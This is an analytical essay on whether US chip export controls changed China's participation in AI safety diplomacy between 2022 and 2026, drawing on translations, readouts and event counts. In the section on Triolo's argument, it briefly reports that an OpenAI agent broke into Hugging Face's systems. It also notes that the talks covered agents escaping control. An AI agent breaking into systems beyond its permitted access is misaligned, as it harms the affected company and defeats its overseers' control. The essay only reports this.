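The earlier and later texts in the table had different audiences, so it is misleading to read the table as showing that the complaint got stronger after 2022. The first texts were for an international audience because China and the United States held no official talks on AI in 2022. After the two countries agreed to hold such talks, China began to publish bilateral readouts that mentioned both AI and the controls.

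China's language softened slightly in the texts it wrote for the world. It objected to exclusive groups in both the ethics paper and the Initiative, but asked only for fewer barriers in the 2025 action plan. Li used stronger language in his speech on the same day as the plan, however, and China had not abandoned its older wording. On 17 November 2025, less than three weeks after Xi and Donald Trump agreed their trade truce, a UN panel on science and technology in Geneva received the 2023 Initiative again, this time as the Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

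According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, amid a series of tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures by China and the United States. He opposed "overstretching the national security concept", as he had in Lima. China's diplomats had used almost the same words in their 2021 paper on military AI, before any of the chip rules.

China's readouts of bilateral meetings changed more. After the meetings in Woodside, Geneva and Lima, China named the United States when it complained about the controls, but the announcement after the Washington summit did not include the complaint.

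Twelve hand-picked texts can't establish a trend. Four of them come from bilateral meetings held under Biden and only one from a meeting with Trump. China issued many other statements on AI in these years, and replacing a few of the twelve with speeches to domestic audiences, or with the readouts of the Beijing and Shenzhen summits, could change the pattern. The grades are also judgements, as the Lima case shows, and a second reader might grade the texts that mention barriers differently.

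The scale measures how directly China identified the United States, but not how harshly it spoke. In its submission on the Global Digital Compact, China accused "individual countries" (个别国家) of turning technology and trade into weapons, and of using security as an excuse to contain and suppress others. This language is much angrier than the Initiative's, but both texts get the grade "unnamed practice". The scale also does not show how much of a text the complaint takes up. In the Geneva readout, the complaint is one sentence, and the rest describes a constructive discussion.

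China's published statements may also be milder than what its officials said in meetings. Former Biden administration officials said the Chinese side in Geneva tied progress on AI safety to removing the chip controls, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). China's readout mentions both subjects but does not make one a condition of the other, so if the officials are right, it omits the most important thing China said in Geneva about the controls.

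### What the translations change

The official English version of the Initiative is softer than the Chinese original, in which the government opposes "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI development and "maliciously" cutting off the global AI supply chain. The English version omits "maliciously" both times and replaces "cutting off" with "disrupting".

They also changed a sentence about propaganda and foreign interference. The Chinese text opposes using a technological lead (*jishu youshi*, 技术优势) to manipulate public opinion and interfere in other countries' affairs, which points to the countries that are ahead in AI. The English version opposes "using AI technologies" for those purposes, which could apply to any country, including China.

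The English version of the 2022 ethics paper complains of "malicious obstruction". The 2023 Initiative objects only to obstruction in English, but its Chinese text keeps the accusation of malice. Anyone who compared only the English texts would get the false impression that Beijing had toned down its language after a year of chip controls.

The Woodside readout is more mixed:

| Subject | Chinese text, translated literally | Official English |
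|---|---|---|
| American measures | The US "continually" takes measures aimed at China | "U.S. actions against China" |
| Their effect | Suppressing Chinese technology "is" containing China's development | "nothing but a move to contain" China's development |
| The request | China "hopes" the US will take its concerns seriously | "It is important that the U.S. side take China's concerns seriously" |

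The English readout leaves out "continually" (不断), which in Xinhua's Chinese text presents the restrictions as a long series of hostile acts. But the English description of their effect is at least as harsh, and the request is firmer, so a diplomat in Washington who read only the English would not have underestimated the complaint.

In Lima, too, the English version used a stronger word than the Chinese. In Han and Yang's Chinese text, Xi called containing China "unwise" and *bu kequ* (不可取), which means inadvisable or undesirable. The ministry translated *bu kequ* as "unacceptable". The Chinese version also gives Xi's lessons from the previous four years in the first person, while the English says that "he listed the following". The use of the first person led the Lowy Institute to suggest that the ministry might have copied parts of the Chinese version from the speech Xi delivered.

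The official English version of China's statement on the Geneva talks refers to American "repression", while Geopolitechs translated the same word as "pressure". The Chinese word was probably *daya* (打压), which means to suppress or keep down and is common in such complaints. At Woodside, the official translators had translated it as "stifling". Different English words that seem to show a change in tone can therefore come from the same Chinese word.

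None of these differences would change a grade in the table, because the translators did not add or remove the name of the United States. The Initiative is the only text they clearly softened. Beijing wanted other governments to support it more than any of the other texts, which may explain the milder English. But this is only one case, and the English overview of the Lima meeting kept the phrase "malicious moves", so the translators did not routinely remove such words.

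### Safety as a possible means of containment

Most of these complaints were about technology the United States would not sell. In 2026 a Chinese state media outlet raised the concern that the safety talks themselves might serve to hold China back.

Before the AI talks resumed in September, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that the talks could become another American attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a Bloomberg column by Catherine Thorbecke. She attributed the suspicion to Washington's earlier use of "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls. In her view, Chinese officials "clearly fear" that Washington could use AI safety in the same way.

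The fear is that Washington could use a safety agreement to argue for keeping more chips out of China. This could happen if the two governments agreed that models above a certain level of ability were too dangerous to release without strict testing, and American companies had already passed that level but Chinese companies had not. In his July speech, Xi both said that AI must always remain under human control and opposed "placing one country's security over that of others".

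Yuyuan Tantian does not speak for the government, though, and Thorbecke was inferring what officials thought. The warning may also have been meant to prepare the Chinese public to be sceptical if the talks failed, and to signal to American negotiators that proposals for limits would meet resistance. Beijing still went ahead with the talks.

Around the same time, the United States gave Beijing a new reason for suspicion. American officials and companies were debating whether Chinese developers had distilled leading American models (trained their own models on the stronger models' outputs). *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts that Scott Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

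Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and to stop treating every development in AI as part of their rivalry. She did not conclude that China should stay away from the talks, and she criticised Beijing for not having published a clear agenda of its own, which left the United States to propose many of the topics. Her request about timing was more practical than asking for the controls to be lifted, because Washington could meet it by changing a date. Washington did not do so, and the rule on remote access came out eleven days before the reported date of the November round.

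### The missing complaint of September 2026

On 26 September 2026, the day after Xi's state visit to Washington ended, China's foreign ministry announced eight results, including the dialogue on AI risks. The Korea Times reported that the ministry left out its usual complaint about American technology restrictions. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, found the lack of attention to export controls at the summit "especially strange", because Xi had regularly raised them with Biden.

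Most of the chip controls that Washington had introduced since 2022 remained in force. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed them at the AI talks in New York. He also said the US had excluded export controls "that are national security issues" from that week's trade talks.

Chan's explanation was China's growing confidence in its own chips. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of the domestic market for AI servers in 2026, with the foreign share falling to 21 percent from 34 percent in 2025. Other estimates put the 2025 foreign share much higher but also show a decline.

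However, market share is an imperfect measure of confidence. Beijing had limited how many H200s Chinese companies could buy, and American controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. Chinese suppliers would therefore have gained customers even if their products were much worse. Chinese developers were also still renting American chips abroad, which they would have had less reason to do if domestic chips met all their needs.

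A simpler explanation for the silence on the controls is the type of document. The September announcement listed what the two governments had agreed, so it was unlikely to include an objection that produced no result. The Woodside and Lima readouts were long accounts of what Xi said, with room for his grievances. But this can't fully explain the silence, because the two governments' early readouts did not directly mention the controls either, and neither did their accounts of the Busan truce in 2025.

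Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thought domestic politics had kept both governments quiet. Powerful groups in the United States wanted tighter controls, and others in China wanted the country to stop relying on American chips, so any sign of progress could have looked like a concession. Triolo also thought Beijing had probably sought assurances that Washington would not add new controls, which Chinese officials would regard as a breach of the truce.

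He may have been right, because the commerce ministry made that argument on 17 November when it protested against the rule on remote access. According to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the ministry also expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and said the rule threatened the stability of global chip supply chains.

Beijing's position may not have changed since September, despite the ministry's anger. Beijing had protested against earlier rules too, and this was a new restriction. It seems to have been willing to keep quiet about the existing controls for the sake of the truce, but not about new ones. Confidence in Chinese chips may have made it easier to keep quiet, but it can't explain why the ministry then protested so strongly.

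Triolo had also predicted that China would retaliate against new controls by restricting more exports of rare earths and related equipment. China had not done so by early December.

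## Did participation shrink, hold or move?

China kept signing and proposing texts on AI in the months after most of the chip rules, and most of its refusals came at other times. That counts against the idea that each new rule led it to withdraw, but there were few cases and many of the dates overlap.

The table lists eleven American measures and what China did in the 90 days before and after each. The numbers in brackets are days from the measure. Each text is dated to the day governments adopted or published it. "Signed" includes co-sponsoring a resolution, joining a consensus and agreeing to something in a summit readout. "Proposed" includes founding a body, and "declined" includes attending a meeting but withholding endorsement. The table leaves out stand-alone additions to the Entity List, the revoked Huawei licences, training workshops and speeches that repeated an earlier proposal.

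| US measure | Effect | 90 days before | 90 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first chip rule | Tighter | Paper on autonomous weapons: proposed (July) | Ethics paper: proposed (40) |
| 17 October 2023: second chip rule | Tighter | None | Global AI Governance Initiative: proposed (1); Bletchley Declaration: signed (15); Bletchley testing session: not invited (16); AI talks agreed at Woodside: signed (29) |
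| 29 March 2024: revision | Corrections | American-led UN resolution: signed (8) | Geneva talks: attended (46); Seoul leaders' session: not invited (53); Seoul ministers' statement: declined (54) |
| 2 December 2024: memory and equipment | Tighter | Seoul text on military AI: declined (83); capacity-building plan: proposed (68); Lima nuclear statement: signed (16); network of safety institutes: not invited (12) | Group of Friends: proposed (December); Paris statement: signed (71) |
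| 13–15 January 2025: diffusion framework and factory rule | Tighter | Lima: signed (58); network: not invited (54); Group of Friends: proposed (December) | Paris: signed (29) |
| 9 April 2025: H20 licence requirement | Tighter | Paris: signed (57) | None |
| 13 May 2025: framework dropped, warning on Huawei chips | Mixed | None | Shanghai action plan: proposed (74); cooperation organisation: proposed (74) |
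| 14 July 2025: H20 sales to resume | Looser | None | Action plan and organisation: proposed (12); UN panel and dialogue: signed (43); Security Council debate: attended (72) |
| 29 September 2025: Affiliates Rule | Tighter | Action plan and organisation: proposed (65); UN panel and dialogue: signed (34); Security Council: attended (5) | None |
| 8 December 2025: H200 sales to be allowed | Looser | Security Council: attended (75) | A Coruña text on military AI: declined (February); New Delhi declaration: signed (February) |
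| 16 November 2026: remote access | Tighter | New York talks: attended (57); dialogue and incident channel: signed (52) | Human control of AI, raised by Xi in Shenzhen: proposed (3) |

### One row worked through

For the rule of 17 October 2023, the window runs from 19 July 2023 to 15 January 2024. No Chinese act is recorded in the window before the rule, and all three recorded after it were acts of participation. China launched its Initiative one day after the rule, signed the Bletchley Declaration on day 15 and on day 29 agreed at Woodside to hold talks. The hosts left China out of the Bletchley testing session on day 16.

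The table does not show that tighter controls made China more active. Chinese officials must have written the Initiative before the rule appeared, and Britain had sent its invitation a month before the rule. The left-hand cell would also not be empty if the window were one day longer, because China's ambassador addressed the Security Council on AI on 18 July, 91 days before the rule.

The same problem affects the totals. Across the eight measures marked "tighter" or "mixed", China attended, signed or proposed something twelve times in the 90 days before a measure and ten times in the 90 days after. An act is counted once for each window it falls in. A 91-day window would raise the first figure to fourteen, because the Security Council speech and the Paris summit would each enter another row. The last window also had 72 days left to run on 4 December 2026. The gap is too small, and too sensitive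 to the length of the window, to be evidence of a decline.

### The count by channel and year

The next table counts each act once and adds those that fell outside every window, such as the summit in The Hague and China's UN resolution of July 2024.

| Year | Talks with Washington | Summits and networks led by others | UN and China-led bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, from 7 October | None | None | 1 proposed |
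| 2023 | 1 signed | 2 signed, 1 declined, 1 not invited | 1 attended, 1 proposed |
| 2024 | 1 attended, 1 signed | 2 declined, 2 not invited | 1 signed, 4 proposed |
| 2025 | None | 1 signed | 1 signed, 1 attended, 2 proposed |
| 2026, to 4 December | 1 attended, 2 signed, 1 proposed | 1 signed, 1 declined | 4 proposed |

China's four proposals of 2026 are the two July plans, the chair's statement at that month's World AI Conference, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in Shanghai by September. Xiao writes that some in Washington saw the organisation as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains.

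Over the whole period, China added proposals of its own without a lasting fall in its activity elsewhere. A move to other venues looks most likely in 2024, when China signed nothing at summits led by other countries and made four proposals of its own. But that year it also met American officials in Geneva and agreed to the nuclear statement in Lima, and the US made no major change to its chip rules until December. China then signed the Paris summit statement in February 2025, weeks after two further sets of US chip rules.

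China signed four of the eight texts that other governments offered it at summits, including three of the four on civilian AI but only one of the four on military AI. At least three of the four it declined were more specific than the ones it signed: the American declaration in The Hague, the Seoul ministers' statement and the Seoul text on military AI.

None of the four refusals came in the 90 days after a measure that tightened the controls, though China declined the Seoul military text 83 days before one. China declined the Seoul ministers' statement 218 days after the October 2023 rule and the Seoul military text 329 days after it. It signed at Bletchley 15 days after a tightening and in Paris 29 days after one. If chip rules were causing the refusals, the refusals would probably have followed new rules more closely than the signatures did. Eight texts are too few to rule out coincidence,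 but how demanding a text was predicts China's answer better than the date of the last chip rule does.

### Weaknesses of the count

The first table contains fewer distinct events than it appears to because its windows overlap. Washington issued or changed rules six times between December 2024 and September 2025, so the Paris statement appears in three rows.

Officials had also arranged many of the meetings before the US rule closest to them in date. In September 2026, the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報) reported in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* that Scott Bessent expected another meeting in Shenzhen in November on AI risks, including AI agents that escape control. The report came eight weeks before the rule on remote access. If the talks took place, Beijing chose not to cancel them, which takes less goodwill than starting new ones.

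The three entries marked "not invited" record decisions by other governments. The rivalry that led Washington to restrict chip exports may also have made its allies reluctant to include China, in which case the controls and the missing invitations share a cause, but neither led to the other.

The count also gives equal weight to entries that differ greatly in importance. A speech to the Security Council counts as much as seven hours of talks in Geneva, and the Paris statement counts as much as the Bletchley Declaration, which said far more about the dangers of AI. A stricter count would include only commitments on AI risk that are specific enough for an outsider to tell if they were broken. The Lima sentence on nuclear launch decisions would probably qualify, and the incident channel would if the two governments agreed on what they must report. China made both commitments to the United States,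 the country restricting China's access to chips.

### What Beijing suspended over Taiwan

Beijing sometimes suspends official talks in protest and says why. In August 2022 it cut off talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control and nuclear proliferation, citing American arms sales to the island. The former US diplomat Jay Kimmel adds two older cases: NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the collision of a Chinese jet with an American EP-3 surveillance plane.

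Beijing has never publicly suspended an AI channel over chips, but it did suspend climate talks with Washington over Taiwan. The climate talks are the best comparison because climate change, like AI risk, endangers both countries and has nothing to do with Taiwan. Beijing probably ranks Taiwan above chips because it sees Taiwan as a question of sovereignty. It has responded to US chip controls mainly with economic measures, such as bans on mineral exports and investigations of American chip companies.

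But Beijing had few opportunities to suspend AI talks over chips. The two governments had an agreed AI dialogue only from November 2023 to January 2025 and again from May 2026. Washington issued major new chip rules three times in those periods, in December 2024, January 2025 and November 2026. No AI meeting was scheduled the first two times, so November 2026 is the only real test, and its result was still unknown in early December.

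The Taiwan crisis and the first chip rule were not independent events, which further complicates the 2022 comparison. The Wire China (2025) reports that Biden officials privately told Nvidia in August 2022, the month of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, that it needed licences for its A100 and H100 chips. A former official said China's military reaction to the visit had created an "enabling environment" for controls already in preparation. Beijing had also closed several official channels by October, so it had fewer left to close in protest at the rule.

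A government can also stop using a channel without announcing it. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 balloon incident, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis phone line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. The lack of a public suspension is good evidence that Beijing did not want an open break over chips, but it is little evidence of how useful the talks were.

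### Do the controls empty the talks of content?

Paul Triolo, the consultant who wrote The Cairo Review essay, argues that the controls antagonise Beijing and make serious discussion harder. In May 2026 he criticised a policy memo from the American developer Anthropic that called for tighter controls. Domino Theory, a news site, quotes him as saying that a strategy blaming Chinese progress on "illicit extraction, loopholes, and authoritarian ambition" will make technical dialogue on safety harder.

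To discuss how a dangerous model might escape its safeguards, each side has to reveal something about what its own models can do. A government that expects the other to use this information to justify more controls will send diplomats who offer only general statements. Triolo also notes that blacklisting Chinese AI organisations makes it harder for them to take part in international conferences. He is more worried that, without dialogue, one government will believe the other is close to a decisive lead and consider attacking its data centres.

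Geneva is the best evidence for his view, since the American participants complained that the Chinese side kept returning to export controls. An episode from July 2026 also shows how blacklisting can hinder safety cooperation. According to Xiao, an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain an OpenAI agent that had broken into systems at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. BIS put Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, on the Entity List in January 2025. Anyone could download the model, so using it did not require contact with Z.ai, but routine safety work would.

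The rest of the record fits Triolo's argument less well. China accepted the Lima sentence after two years of controls. Experts, at least, could still talk in detail while the controls were in force. Within a month of BIS's January rules, Chinese experts in Paris proposed warning thresholds for catastrophic risk. In 2026 Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told KPBS that several unofficial discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer had been "very substantive".

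Triolo's proposed remedy has been partly tested. In 2025 he suggested that Washington build confidence by easing controls on chips for inference (running a finished model rather than training one). He named the H20 as such a chip, and that July Washington promised to let Nvidia sell it again. No agreement on AI talks followed for ten months. But the test was hardly fair, because the Trump administration presented the decision as part of a trade deal and did not ask for safety talks.

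### Can the two governments keep chips and safety apart?

Other analysts think the controls and the talks can proceed side by side. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China at Biden's National Security Council, as saying that even an escalation of export controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". Like McGuire, they want to keep export controls off the agenda of the AI talks.

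Their reasons differ. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, wants a narrow agenda so that Washington can keep tightening the controls during the talks. He expects little from the talks until China's position weakens. MacCarthy and Schonander want regular exchanges of technical methods, with neither side making its steps conditional on the other's. They use Matt Sheehan's term "parallel" for this approach. They also warn Washington against using the safety talks as a second export control, for example by pressing China to stop releasing open-source models.

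Safety methods shared in such exchanges may also make Chinese models more capable, so the Carnegie Endowment suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. Where technical exchange seems too risky, officials could discuss broad approaches to testing instead.

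In practice, the same people handle both chip controls and AI safety talks. The L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent pushed for months for action on China's access to advanced chips and got the November rule hours before he left for Asia, where he planned to discuss AI safety with Vice Premier He Lifeng. American officials said the controls were not negotiable, but Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, said the Chinese "will certainly bring them up". Kimmel advises leaving export controls to the economic channels, but the AI dialogue is now part of one of those channels.

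Even so, the summit in Shenzhen gave McGuire some support. The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, which also notes that China's readout did not mention AI chips. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the same readout included a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI. Xi referred only to disagreements that the two sides should manage "constructively". MacCarthy and Schonander have in mind a working exchange between experts, which is a much higher bar than a pledge.

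An earlier test came in June, a month after the presidents had agreed to hold AI talks, when Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its most capable models, Mythos and Fable. It later lifted the order for Fable but kept the stronger Mythos restricted to approved American users. The order applied to AI models rather than chips and affected users in many countries, but China still came to New York in September.

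### Does the American lead bring China to the table?

Bessent goes further and treats American superiority as the reason for the talks. According to Domino Theory, he told CNBC in May, "I do not think we would be having the same discussions" if China were as far ahead. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two countries would keep competing on AI but had to work together to reduce its risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

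McGuire develops the argument further. He puts the American lead at eight months and thinks that China still hopes to close it, and will reject any limit on its own AI as long as it does. He thinks much tighter controls could stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months, because he expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He argues that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both sides, and would comply because the United States could detect and punish cheating.

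Anthropic supports tighter controls for a different reason. In its view, if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would be under pressure to release products before testing them properly, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Bessent's claim doesn't explain the timing of the talks. The United States was ahead throughout these years, including 2025, when the two governments held no AI talks. As far as anyone can measure, its lead was also shrinking when the talks resumed. Fortune (2025) cited experts who put the lead at one to two years at most in August 2025, whereas McGuire's figure for 2026 is eight months.

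McGuire can reply that Washington never applied the pressure he recommends, since Chinese companies could still rent, smuggle or legally buy American chips. That is true, but then nothing since 2022 could have proved him wrong. Nuclear weapons are a better test, and the evidence there counts against him. China has long had far fewer than the United States, and Kimmel observes that it appears to be racing towards parity "rather than negotiate controls from 'behind'". McGuire himself describes China's long refusal to accept arms control. If China fell further behind in AI, it might likewise build faster and distrust American proposals more.

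His view of what China will accept is better supported. China has agreed to no clear limit on its own AI apart from the nuclear sentence in Lima, which he considers a special case. He also argued that it took the Cuban missile crisis for Washington and Moscow to agree on a hotline in 1963, and that Chinese leaders have no such experience. Beijing has since agreed to an incident channel without a comparable crisis, although neither Beijing nor Washington has said how it will work.

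Other factors explain the changes in China's participation at least as well as the chip controls do. AI models became much more capable, and MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement of Mythos in April 2026 the turning point for official talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told KPBS he had noticed that his Chinese counterparts now considered AI "too important not to have these dialogues". Overall relations between the two countries also mattered, since the agreements at Woodside, Lima and Beijing all came at summits where both presidents wanted to appear in control of the rivalry. American interest in talks fell in 2025 and recovered in the spring of 2026.

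### Chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, believes Washington should consider explicitly trading looser chip controls for Chinese safety commitments. He calls the controls "an act of aggression", according to Domino Theory, and argues that the United States should be willing to compromise on them because they have not stopped China from building powerful AI.

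In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Mallaby also raised the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure uranium, but there is no agreed way to check how a foreign company trained a model or whether it ran a safety test honestly.

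Critics of trading chips for safety commitments start from that problem. McGuire says Washington would have to hope that China kept its word and did not use its new capabilities against American security. Chip shipments are also harder to reverse than safety promises. If Washington shipped 100,000 chips in return for a promise to test models before release, and the testing stopped a year later, the chips would still be running in China. Rented computing power would be easier to withdraw, but the rule of 16 November restricts such rentals.

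Past promises also give reason for doubt. Kimmel cites a 2015 agreement in which Xi and Barack Obama said that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement was short-lived, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

Singer rejects trading chips for safety because he prefers a narrow discussion of extreme risks. He points out that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory already runs its own tests for them, and that an Anthropic co-founder found its results similar to his company's. This suggests that the trade would also give Beijing a reason to withhold safety measures it would otherwise have taken for its own protection.

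Washington can no longer easily object that chip controls are too important to trade. In 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell restricted chips in return for a share of the revenue, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for rare earths. Fortune wrote that the revenue deal turned the controls into "something like a bargaining chip". Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked why the government should not expand it to other products and industries. But no published deal has included a Chinese promise on AI safety.

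A more practical difficulty is that Washington may no longer have a chip to offer that Beijing would make concessions to get. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. If so, China would also concede less to have them lifted. China's response to the H200 partly supports this. Soon after Trump announced that he would allow its sale, FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) noted reports that Beijing would limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from its subsidy programmes. By mid-May 2026 Chinese companies had bought no H200s, which Brookings attributed to Beijing's objections.

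The American terms, which included compulsory testing, were also demanding. The Next Web reported that Nvidia could sell China no more than half as many H200s as it sold in the United States, and that buyers had to certify that they would not use the chips for military purposes. China's refusal of the H200 on those terms does not show that it would refuse something better on easier terms.

The better chips are Nvidia's Blackwell line, which Washington still bars from sale to China. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that the United States could allow China to buy them in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If Beijing can expect to get the chips by waiting, it has less reason to make promises on safety in exchange for them.
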